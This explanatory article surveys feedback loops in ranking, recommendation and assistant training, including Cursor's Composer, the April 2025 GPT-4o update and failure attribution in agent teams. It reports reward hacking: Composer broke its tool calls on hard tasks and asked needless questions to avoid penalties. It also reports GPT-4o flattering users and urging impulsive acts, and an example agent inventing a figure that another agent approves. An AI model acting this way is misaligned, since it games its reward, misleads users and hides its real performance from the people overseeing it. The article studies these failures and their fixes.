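*Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) examines this problem in *two-tower models*, which have one part for an item's relevance and another for the effect of its position. If the old program always showed the same items in the same order, such a model can't estimate a separate relevance for each item. Estimating it requires either random swaps or similar items in different positions. For example, a travel site could compare two hotels with the same price and rating that appeared in different positions, but only if price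 and rating capture what users care about.

This can be a problem for companies whose search engines already work well. According to *Unidentified and Confounded?*, recent studies found that as the program in use got better at putting relevant items first, two-tower models trained on its clicks got steadily worse. A lack of swaps may partly explain this, because a very good program nearly always puts the most relevant items in the most visible slots. But the decline was gradual, which suggests that the old program also affects the new model in other ways.

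Some methods avoid experiments by estimating relevance and position effects together. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) argues that this can require an accurate model of relevance, which is what the company was trying to build. Estimates of position effects can still be useful. In *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search*, Aslanyan and Porwal (2018) used them to train a ranking model for eBay that did significantly better than an uncorrected model in tests on stored data.

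Weighting cannot estimate how often users would have clicked an item that the system never showed, because the item had no chance of being seen and there are no clicks to weight. Police records have the same gap for places where no officer went and nobody called.

### When retraining settles on the wrong answer

Suppose a company ignores position bias and retrains its model on the latest log, ranking items by their click rates. With B on top, B gets 0.2 clicks per visit and A gets 0.075, so the new model's predictions are correct and it keeps B on top. If A had started on top, the rates would have been 0.3 for A and 0.05 for B, and A would have stayed there. Putting A on top produces more clicks in total, but a company that started with B on top would never find that ranking by retraining this way.

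Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on those data gives the same model.

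A stable model need not be the best one, even if models are judged only by their prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. The same mathematics can describe a film site where half the visitors are thriller fans. If the site predicts a 50% chance of a click for everyone, 70% of fans and 30% of the others click on a thriller. Fans' real click rate rises by 2 points for every 10 points the site adds to its prediction for them, perhaps because the site displays the film more prominently. The others' click rate falls by 2 points for every 10 points the site takes off its prediction for them.

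The first retrained model predicts 70% for fans, whose click rate then rises to 74%. The next model predicts 74%, and the click rate rises to 74.8%. The predictions soon settle at 75%, where they match the click rate. But the model with the smallest average squared error predicts 83.3% for fans, although only 76.7% of them then click. This overestimate pushes the two groups' click rates further apart, which makes individual clicks easier to predict. The model's error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model.

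So minimizing prediction error is not necessarily a good goal either. In the example of A and B, the ranking with fewer clicks has the smaller total squared error (0.229 against 0.258), because rare clicks are easier to predict. A company that wants to show people relevant items has to measure relevance separately.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error has a suitable mathematical shape. Under similar conditions, the stable model is close to the best one. When these conditions fail, retraining may never settle, as with the hospital alerts that switched on and off.

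*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once a model's influence on its data is even slightly too strong, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player gains by changing only their own strategy. No efficient general method is known for finding such an equilibrium.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a single stable model may not exist, and considers mixtures of models that are stable on average. Similarly, the hospital that kept all its old records made predictions that were right on average but not in any single year.

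### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A system can also misread its own choices while it is running, before anyone retrains it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in sequence models, which predict the next item in a series, such as a word in a text or a move in a game. Developers can turn such a model into an agent by training it on records of an expert's actions and having it carry out the actions it predicts.

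In the paper's main example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. The model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. Every opened box in these records contained the prize, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

Now the model has to choose a box. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random, say box 1. In the training data, the prize was there every time box 1 was opened, so the model now predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *delusion*.

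The solution is to treat the model's own action as an *intervention*, a change made from outside the process that produced the training data. In the notation of causal inference, *do*(open box 1) means that someone opened box 1 regardless of where the prize was. The two readings give different answers:

P(prize in box 1 | expert opened box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | *do*(open box 1)) = 1/2

The model can learn what a box contains by opening it, but not from its own choice of box. The error occurs even with an imperfect expert. If the expert had been right 80% of the time, a model choosing at random would predict an 80% chance of a prize but find one only half the time.

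The same distinction applies to a news site. A story's position at the top of the page is evidence that it is important if an editor who has read the day's stories put it there, but not if a program put it there at random. A model trained on the editor's pages could treat the program's choice as the editor's judgment unless the log records who made it.

Ortega and colleagues also imagine a fast-food chatbot that tells a customer cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer replies that the menu has tacos, and the chatbot agrees but goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. In their account, the chatbot treats its own earlier sentence as evidence about the menu. Their argument does not show how often real chatbots make this mistake.

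The problem disappears if the model has access to everything relevant that the expert knew, because the expert's choice then adds no information. It may also be small if the model's observations are enough to reveal the task. Otherwise, the model needs some information about what caused what. Ortega and colleagues show that a system can learn to treat its own actions differently from outside observations, but only if its training distinguishes the two.

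### Five kinds of feedback loop

The examples so far involve feedback at different points in a system. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) distinguishes five kinds of feedback loop by what the system's decision changes. The classification first appeared in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), which Baumann wrote with Nicolò Pagan and four others. They simulated each kind separately on a platform that had 1,000 users in two groups and recommended a single item.

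| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | People leave after poor recommendations | One group fell from 504 users to 89 |
| Individual | People themselves | News recommendations change readers' opinions | The groups' interests moved to opposite extremes |
| Feature | What the system measures about people | Recommendations change a user's click history | An initial underestimate of one group's interest disappeared |
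| Model | Which cases enter the training data | The site learns only about items it showed | Errors lasted much longer for the group with less initial interest |
| Outcome | The result the model is meant to predict | A recommendation makes a click more likely | Predictions ended up about 0.2 away from true interest, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

Oakland's simulated patrols created a model loop, because officers added records only from the places they visited. The hospital alerts created an outcome loop, because they changed whether patients deteriorated. One system can have several loops at once. For example, a recommended video may get more clicks because of its position, change the viewer's tastes and drive another viewer off the site.

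Feedback can reduce errors as well as worsen them. In the feature loop, the system initially underestimated the second group's interest by 0.2, and new clicks gradually corrected this. But the simulation assumed that the new clicks measured interest accurately, and position bias would prevent that on a real site.

Knowing which loop is present helps in choosing a remedy. Showing some items at random can address a model loop by filling gaps in the training data. It does less for an individual loop, because people's interests may already have changed. Random choices would correctly measure those new interests, but not what people would have liked if the system had shown them something else earlier.

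Baumann and colleagues also describe *adversarial* loops, in which people change their behaviour to get a better decision. A loan applicant might open several credit lines to improve their credit score without becoming any more able to repay. Even a log that records everything correctly then becomes a worse guide to applicants' ability to repay.

### Language models trained on recommendation logs

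Companies have begun to adapt large language models, the kind behind chatbots, to recommend products and videos. In *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at Meta (2026) argue that raw logs are poor training data for these models. If someone loves jazz but the system recommends only pop, the log will contain no sign of an interest in jazz. They warn that a language model could learn these distortions more thoroughly than a simpler model. Its recommendations would then produce even more skewed logs for the next round of training. The researchers give reasons to expect this cycle but don't measure it.

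Their alternative is to train on invented histories. They used a public dataset of 1.2 billion interactions from an online marketplace to work out which items tended to attract the same users. They linked these items in a network, and a program moved through it at random, usually following the stronger links. Each path became the history of an imaginary user. The program didn't pick items from a page of results, so no item in these histories had a slot.

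The researchers first tested the data on four standard recommendation models, which had to predict what real users did next. All four did better when trained on the invented histories than on the real ones. For one of them, SASRec, the share of real next items that appeared among its top 100 suggestions rose by 130%.

The invented histories also spread attention more evenly across items. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item appears equally often and near 1 when a few items dominate, was about 0.64, compared with more than 0.95 for real logs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some popularity bias remains, because popular items have stronger links in the network.

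They describe position bias as zero by construction. That is true of how the program generates each path, but the links come from the original interactions. If B got more clicks than A because it had a better slot, B could also have stronger links and appear in more of the invented histories. Averaging over many users would not remove this error if B had the better slot for all of them. The network also cannot learn about an item that the old system never showed to anyone.

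The test has a similar limitation, because it uses real interactions that the old system helped to produce. The improvement is good evidence that the invented histories help a model predict those interactions, but weaker evidence that the model would find what people prefer when given other choices. Zhang and colleagues report that a live test of their language model is under way. Such a test would be more informative about those preferences if it showed some items at random.

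## Cursor's Composer and GPT-4o: assistants trained on their users' responses

People reply to AI assistants, correct them, rate their answers, and keep or delete the text they produce. Companies can train the next version of an assistant on these responses. A log of these responses has the same weakness as a log of clicks, because it covers only what the current version did. An assistant can affect its log in more ways than a search engine can, since it can ask a question, fail to start a task, or flatter the user.

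### A new version every five hours

Cursor is a program in which software developers work with AI models. In August, the company announced that SpaceX had bought it (Cursor, 2026), and the product is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). The company's own model, Composer, reads and edits a developer's files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on users' responses.

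Developers of such models normally use reinforcement learning in a simulated environment. The model attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a *reward*, which is a number for how good it was, and training makes actions with high rewards more likely. But a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so Jackson and colleagues also train Composer on real sessions:

1. Release the current version and record how users respond.
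2. Turn billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from these sessions into rewards.
3. Use the rewards to adjust the model.
4. Test the new version to make sure it is not significantly worse.
5. Release it and start again.

The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version being trained rather than an older one that behaved differently.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The number of edits that stayed in the developer's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how reliable the two smaller changes are.

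An A/B test of an assistant can also mislead because people change what they ask for. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an invented example of two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine emails, but the better model produces excellent drafts more often. It also produces a usable draft for 70% of difficult emails, compared with 30% for the other model. People who get an excellent draft come back with a difficult request, so the better model gets mostly difficult requests in the second round. In that round, 72% of its drafts are usable, compared with 83% for the worse model. A company that counted usable drafts would choose the worse model. For the same reason, a model could raise its score by steering people towards easy tasks.

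### Broken tool calls

When Composer needs to read a file or run a command, it writes a *tool call*, an instruction in a fixed format that the software carries out. The software can't carry out an invalid call, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. As a result, a failure counted against the model only if the call was valid. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

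Suppose success earns a reward of +1 and failure −1, and the model has a chance *p* of succeeding. The average reward for a real attempt is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

A discarded example has no effect on training, which here is equivalent to a reward of zero. The broken call therefore has a higher average reward than a real attempt whenever 2*p* − 1 is negative, or *p* is below one half. If the model has a 20% chance of success, the average reward for a real attempt is −0.6.

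Training can produce this habit without ever rewarding a broken call. Suppose the model makes a real attempt at 99% of these hard tasks and breaks the call on the other 1%. For 1,000 tasks, the data then contain 198 successes and 792 failures, but none of the 10 broken calls. Because most recorded attempts fail, training makes real attempts less likely. The probabilities of all the model's possible actions add up to 100%, so other actions become more likely. Training also lowers the probability of any other action that leads to recorded failures, but nothing lowers the probability of a broken call. On tasks where the model succeeds 90% of the time, the same process makes real attempts more likely, and broken calls disappear.

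The change can be easy to miss at first. In a simple version of this training with only these two actions, the share of broken calls takes about seven times as long to rise from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 50%.

Meanwhile, the recorded results improve. Suppose the model attempts 100 easy tasks with a 90% chance of success on each and 100 hard ones with a 20% chance. On average, it completes 110 of the 200, a success rate of 55%. If it makes broken calls on all the hard tasks, the data contain only the easy ones and the recorded success rate rises to 90%, even though users get 90 completed tasks instead of 110.

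The threshold of one half assumes that training uses raw rewards. Many methods first subtract an average, so that only better-than-average results make an action more likely. Suppose there are equal numbers of tasks with success chances of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the average covers only recorded attempts. The average starts at 50%, so training discourages attempts at the two hardest kinds of task. Once the model breaks its calls on those, the average rises to 70%, and training discourages attempts at the 50% tasks too. The average then rises to 80%, and the same happens to the 70% tasks, until the model attempts only the easiest ones.

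Comparing several attempts at the same task avoids this problem, because the difficulty is then the same for every attempt. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on simulated tasks this way. But a developer usually wants only one answer to a request, so live sessions rarely allow such a comparison. Jackson and colleagues do not specify what average, if any, they subtract in live training.

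Cursor's solution was to count broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call then earns −1, which is worse than a real attempt with any chance of success.

A similar choice arises when an attempt exceeds the maximum length. Some researchers leave these attempts out of training, but the *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites a study in which doing so made the model's output grow too quickly. One would expect this if a model can avoid a penalty by running out of space. In small tests, Cursor's researchers saw no benefit from leaving these attempts out, so they kept them in.

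Even if a broken call counts as a mistake, the penalty may be too weak to correct it when the reward covers a whole session. One call to a nonexistent tool among hundreds of valid actions may barely change the final reward, according to an article on the later Composer 2.5 by the website i-SCOOP. Cursor's newer method corrects the error at the step where it occurred. It inserts a hint there, such as a reminder of the available tools, then trains the model to act without the hint as it would have acted with it.

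### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to a developer's code. The model wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits that could lower its reward.

If the model has a 40% chance of making the right edit now and an 80% chance after the developer answers a question, asking is probably worth the delay. But an unnecessary question wastes the developer's time. Suppose the penalty for this is 0.2 on the same scale as the rewards, and let *p* be the model's chance of making the right edit. If the answer would add no useful information, the model should edit whenever the expected reward, 2*p* − 1, is greater than −0.2, which means *p* is above 40%. If the training data includes no penalty for questions, the model will instead ask whenever *p* is below 50%.

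That would produce too many questions, but not a continuing fall in edits. Jackson and colleagues write that the incentive never reversed because of a quirk in the reward function, which they do not describe, and that editing rates would have fallen sharply if nobody had stepped in. A rising average like the one in the example of broken calls could produce this pattern, because each risky edit the model avoided would raise the average that the remaining edits had to beat.

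Cursor's staff noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. They have not published the new formula. A large penalty for questions could have made Composer edit too eagerly, which Cursor also wanted to avoid.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

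The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI thinks this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

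Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.7 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, 0.62 to 0.58. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64. Starting from zero, two changes that each added 20 percentage points to the weight of the ratings could therefore pass separate tests but favor flattery when combined.

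OpenAI's other tests also missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and none of the ones it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called that decision wrong.

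The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Suppose someone shows ChatGPT an angry resignation letter, gets an enthusiastic response and clicks thumbs-up. A week later, they regret sending the letter. The thumbs-up accurately recorded how they felt at the time, and it stays in the log next to the response. But they feel the regret at home or while looking for a new job, where OpenAI has no button to record it.

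OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help, but it is hard to tell which of a user's many conversations caused a later change in satisfaction. People who stop using ChatGPT, for whatever reason, also leave no further ratings.

### Whether real users are harder to fool

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes cheating for rewards a greater risk, but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat becomes, in effect, a bug report. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this argument depends on the reward capturing what users want.

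The GPT-4o update is only partly consistent with it. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback among other signals, and it recognised the problem within days of the full release. But the user ratings it had used as rewards probably pushed the model towards sycophancy, and the people in its A/B test did not alert OpenAI to the problem. Cursor found Composer's excessive questions by monitoring the editing rate, so they are not a good example of users correcting a model either. In both cases, people had to look at something other than the reward to find the problem.

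The argument is stronger for coding than for personal advice, because a developer can run the code and see whether it works. Cursor measures whether an edit stays in the code, which is also harder to influence with flattery than a thumbs-up is. But Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, and a security flaw might go unnoticed for months. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours before a user responds. They think this feedback will be less frequent but clearer, because people will judge a complete result.

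### Who leaves feedback

Most people never rate an assistant's answers, and those who do are not typical. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested how far this could distort an estimate of quality. They used a public set of responses that GPT-4 had scored, and counted a response as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10. They grouped the prompts into 18 topics and discarded those that fitted none, which left 10,232 responses, of which 62.5% were good.

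The researchers then simulated users who rated only some of the responses. Depending on the topic, satisfied users rated 2% to 12% of responses, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating. Only 26.2% of the ratings were positive, about 36 percentage points below the true quality. Morandi and Viswanathan's best method estimated the quality at 54.8%, 7.7 points too low, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%.

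More ratings would not solve the problem, because different explanations can fit the same counts. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 20 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down.

| How much likelier dissatisfied users are to leave a rating | Share of all users who were satisfied |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 25% |
| 3 times | 50% |
| 9 times | 75% |

To choose between these, Morandi and Viswanathan's method needs a rough assumption about how often each group rates responses. They assume that satisfied users rate about 7% of responses and that dissatisfied users are typically two and a half times as likely to rate one. Without such assumptions, their other statistical models missed the true figure by 22 to 33 points.

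Morandi and Viswanathan say that a company can get these assumptions from its own feedback data, but the table gives reason to doubt this. The company can count 60 complaints and 20 compliments without knowing how many satisfied people stayed silent. It could find out by asking a random sample of users, much as Bogotá's survey asked victims whether they had told the police. The test also favours the method, because 7% is the midpoint of the range used in the simulation. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the correction increased the error from 2.5 points to 12.5.

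Correcting for who responds would not have been enough to fix GPT-4o's ratings. The simulation assumes that everyone who leaves a rating judges the response correctly, but someone who likes flattery may give a thumbs-up to bad advice.

### A small model that learns every night

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when a model keeps learning from users for weeks or months. The main experiments used a very small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), as a shopping assistant in a simulated online shop. Each day the model attempted 30 purchases and a simulated customer reacted. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations across two benchmarks, and the longest lasted a year.

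On an exam scored from 0 to 100, the model started at about 14. The choice of judge made a large difference.

| Judge | Score on day 14 | Score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 64 | 61 after a year |
| The model itself, after hearing the customer | 15 | 5 after a year |
| A separate model that reads the customer's reaction | 45 | 15 after 60 days |

When the model judged its own work, its score rose to 52 in the first week and then fell. An earlier version of the separate judge counted polite thanks as success. It gave the highest possible score to a conversation in which the assistant had bought nothing and the customer thanked it warmly for trying and left. Three of the five simulations with this version learned from one to three such failures and collapsed after the first night.

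The version in the table first checks whether the customer gave a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite farewell. The other four later declined too, even though at most 10% of the examples they learned from were failures. They had only about two examples a day, compared with about 20 for the model that learned from true outcomes. Kongsilp does not know whether having so few examples caused the decline.

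Across 97 two-week runs, those that learned from a larger share of failures ended with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81). But this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, since the runs all started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never learned from anything.

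Kongsilp also tested customer-service tasks in which the simulated customer could not see whether the assistant had made the right change in a database. Customers often sincerely thanked the assistant for work that had failed. The judge classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. A larger version of the model, with 1.7 billion parameters, went from completing 23% of its exam tasks to completing 4%. Learning from true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

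These results support Cursor's argument only where users can see whether the work succeeded. They may not carry over directly to Composer, because the customers were simulated and Composer 2 is built on a model with about a trillion parameters. In the shop, the assistant mostly learned to complete a purchase, and "collapse" meant it stopped buying anything.

### Learning different things from the same message

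Users' written comments can be more useful than a rating. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend asked AI models to improve flawed answers from real conversations, with and without the user's comments. Comments raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. These figures are approximate because another AI model judged whether each problem was fixed. Its judgments often differed from those of human reviewers on the real conversations.

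AI judges may not be a good replacement for users' comments. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where an answer written with the user's comment fixed the problem and one written without it did not. When an AI judge compared the two answers without seeing the comment, it preferred the one that fixed the problem in only 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one.

But a comment that improves one answer may not be a good lesson for every answer. If one person asks for a vegan version of a pasta recipe, the assistant should not make all its recipes vegan. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, divide each message into parts and sort them into three types:

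- *Fix* covers anything that every good answer to the original request would need, such as a corrected fact.
- *Spec* covers optional changes that suit a particular case, such as an analogy with a kitchen.
- *Null* covers anything that gives no reliable lesson about the original answer, such as an unrelated request for a poem.

They trained two small add-ons to a fixed model. One learns from the Fix parts and changes the model's usual answers. The other learns from the Spec parts and determines whether a particular answer needs an optional change. Neither learns from the Null parts.

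On a benchmark with simulated feedback, this raised one model's average score from 49.2 to 55.9 and another's from 49.8 to 53.2. With a method that learned from the whole message, the same models scored 49.6 and 48.7. For the second model, teaching both Fix and Spec to the same add-on reduced the score from 53.2 to 51.1, which suggests that keeping them separate accounts for part of the gain.

Training on feedback from real conversations produced less consistent gains. The second model's score on an instruction-following test rose by 3.8 points. But on new requests from the same source as the training data, the share of its answers that an AI judge preferred to the original ones rose by only about one percentage point. Real feedback was also harder to use. An AI model rated the feedback as relevant, specific and clear enough to act on in 97.0% of the tasks with simulated users, compared with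 50.4% of the tasks with real users.

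## Failures in teams of AI agents: where the error shows and where it began

Some AI systems divide a task among several *agents*, language models with separate roles such as searching the web, writing code or checking results. When the team fails, its developers have to work out which agent to fix. Their main evidence is the log, a numbered list of steps, each taken by one agent.

Suppose a user asks a team how many people visited a museum in 2025, and the true figure is 900,000.

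| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Planner | Asks the researcher to find the figure |
| 1 | Researcher | Can't open the museum's annual report and invents a figure of 1.2 million |
| 2 | Checker | Approves the figure without asking for a source |
| 3 | Writer | Publishes 1.2 million |

The failure becomes visible at step 3, but the writer only repeated what the other agents had supplied. Recording the failure there would be like recording a theft on the Underground at the station where the passenger noticed it. In a longer log, dozens of steps may separate the invented figure from the wrong answer, and many of them will look wrong too because they use that figure. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) call the visible problem the *final failure symptom* and point out that it may result from a much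 earlier error.

### Two rules for the same failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a *decisive error* as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. In this hypothetical, everything before the mistake stays unchanged and later steps adjust to the correction. In the museum example, a correct figure at step 1 would have saved the task, and so would a rejection at step 2. The researcher acted first, so the failure is attributed to the researcher.

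*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026), a benchmark, instead looks for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the paper considers the task recoverable until that agent misses it. In its example, one agent makes up a fact and a verifier fails to notice two steps later, so the paper assigns the failure to the verifier. By the same reasoning, the museum failure belongs to the checker. This depends on the agents' job descriptions, because the writer could also have asked for a source at step 3, and so strictly speaking failure was not inevitable until the writer published.

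Correcting either agent would have saved the task, so the choice between them is partly a convention, like the order of places in the English rules for violent deaths. But the two rules can produce opposite statistics. Suppose the researcher invents a figure in 20% of 1,000 tasks and the checker catches half of these, so 100 tasks fail. The first rule attributes all 100 failures to the researcher, while the second attributes them all to the checker, because an invented figure can reach the writer only if the checker approves it.

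Training on these labels would also change the agents in different ways. Under the first rule, the researcher would learn not to invent figures, but the checker would learn nothing from having approved them. Under the second, the checker would learn to ask for sources. If it then caught 75% of invented figures, failures would fall to 50. But nothing would discourage the researcher from inventing figures, which is easier than finding them. If it began inventing them in 40% of tasks, failures would return to 100.

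Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, give a reason to concentrate on the researcher. Later agents can often look up missing information but have trouble recognising made-up information. The paper also extends the definition of the decisive error to failures with several causes, where no single correction would have saved the task. In these cases, the decisive error is the one whose correction would help most.

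### The Who&When study

To test whether AI models can find decisive errors, Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems and called the dataset Who&When. A program had assembled most of the systems, and their 126 logs have at most 10 steps each. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps. The tasks were questions that required web searches and other tools.

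Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o and tried three methods:

- *All-at-once*: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- *Step-by-step*: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
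- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

The table averages the results for the two kinds of log, with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |

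Reading the whole log helped the model find the agent at fault, but it identified the step less accurately than random guessing would. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost none of the right steps. Near misses were more common, and on the Magentic-One logs the all-at-once method came within five steps of the label 43% of the time. *AgentAtlas* (2026) also found many near misses, and suggests that some models pick the step where an error surfaced when the label marks the decision that caused it.

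The labels may not always follow the formal definition, which is based on the earliest decisive error. Under their written guidelines, the experts had to choose the agent that made the most *serious* mistake. An expert who thought that approving an unsourced figure was worse than inventing one would have chosen the checker. The experts also had to name one agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, so every record looks complete whether or not anyone knew the answer. The German software that always filled in a county of infection created the same problem.

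The logs also contain what each agent wrote, but not everything it was given to read. In the museum example, such a log might not show whether the researcher had received an error message or a report with the wrong figure. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their benchmark has 220 failed runs from three systems and includes the agents' inputs. An AI tool that could look up individual steps found the right agent in 65.9% of these runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and background information about the system, these rates fell to 54% and 17%.

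### Results from late 2026

Liao and colleagues published some of the best results on Who&When in October 2026. Their method starts from the final symptom of failure and works backwards through the steps that supplied the information behind it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same thing without making progress. This gives up to four candidate steps, and the method uses a language model to judge whether correcting each one would have made the task succeed.

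With GPT-4o, the method found the right step in 50.0% of the short logs and 32.8% of the Magentic-One logs, compared with 45.6% and 29.3% for the best earlier method. The gain on the Magentic-One logs is only two logs out of 58. The final check uses a model to estimate what would have happened, because nobody reran the task. Agreement with the experts is therefore better evidence that the method imitates their judgment than that it finds causes.

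Newer models do about as well without any special method. In another paper from October, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked several models to name the step. GPT-5.6 Terra was right on 52.4% of the short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 on 39.3% of the Magentic-One logs. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 logs, so the differences from Liao's results could easily be due to chance.

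Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know why smaller models do so badly. They recorded the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads each step, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the failing step from them. With the best prompting method, Qwen 7B, a small open model, identified the right step in 14.3% of the short logs, compared with 47.6% for the classifier. They conclude that the model's internal numbers contain information about the error that is missing from its answer.

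They then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the error and those that wrote the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30.2% on the short logs, but only from 7.1% to 10.7% on the Magentic-One logs.

However, the classifier had an advantage because it learned from logs the experts had labelled, while the model was given no such examples. Some of the gap may come from the classifier learning which kinds of step the experts tend to mark. Giving the model the same labelled examples would make the comparison fairer.

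### From labels to rewards

A team of agents usually receives one reward for the whole run, based on whether the final answer was right. If the museum task fails, simple training on that reward makes all four steps less likely, including the planner's sensible request. If the decisive error were labeled, developers could give a reward of −1 to that step only.

Developers could also use the label to sort the remaining steps. According to *HPFA* (2026), models that locate the first error in a chain of reasoning let developers credit the steps before it separately from those after it. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes a more selective method for teams, in which a judge decides whether each message after the critical error went along with the failure or worked against it. Training then favours the messages that worked against it, so an agent that tried to repair the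 damage isn't penalised along with the one that caused it.

No published experiment seems to have trained a team of agents on labels like those in Who&When. At present, such training could do harm. If a method finds the right step in a third of long logs, two-thirds of the penalties go to the wrong steps. Penalties scattered at random would mostly slow training. But if they often fell on the writer because failures show up there, the writer could learn to avoid publishing good figures.

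In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used step labels to train a model that diagnoses failures. They made the labels by replaying failed runs and planting errors in other runs. Feedback from this model improved the performance of existing teams by 4.8% to 14.2%, though the teams themselves were not trained on the labels.

The experiment that comes closest to rewarding single steps uses no labels. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) have an agent write several alternative messages at the same point in a run, then let the team finish the task several times from each one. If one message leads to the right answer in three of four continuations and another in one of four, the first gets a reward of +0.5 and the second −0.5.

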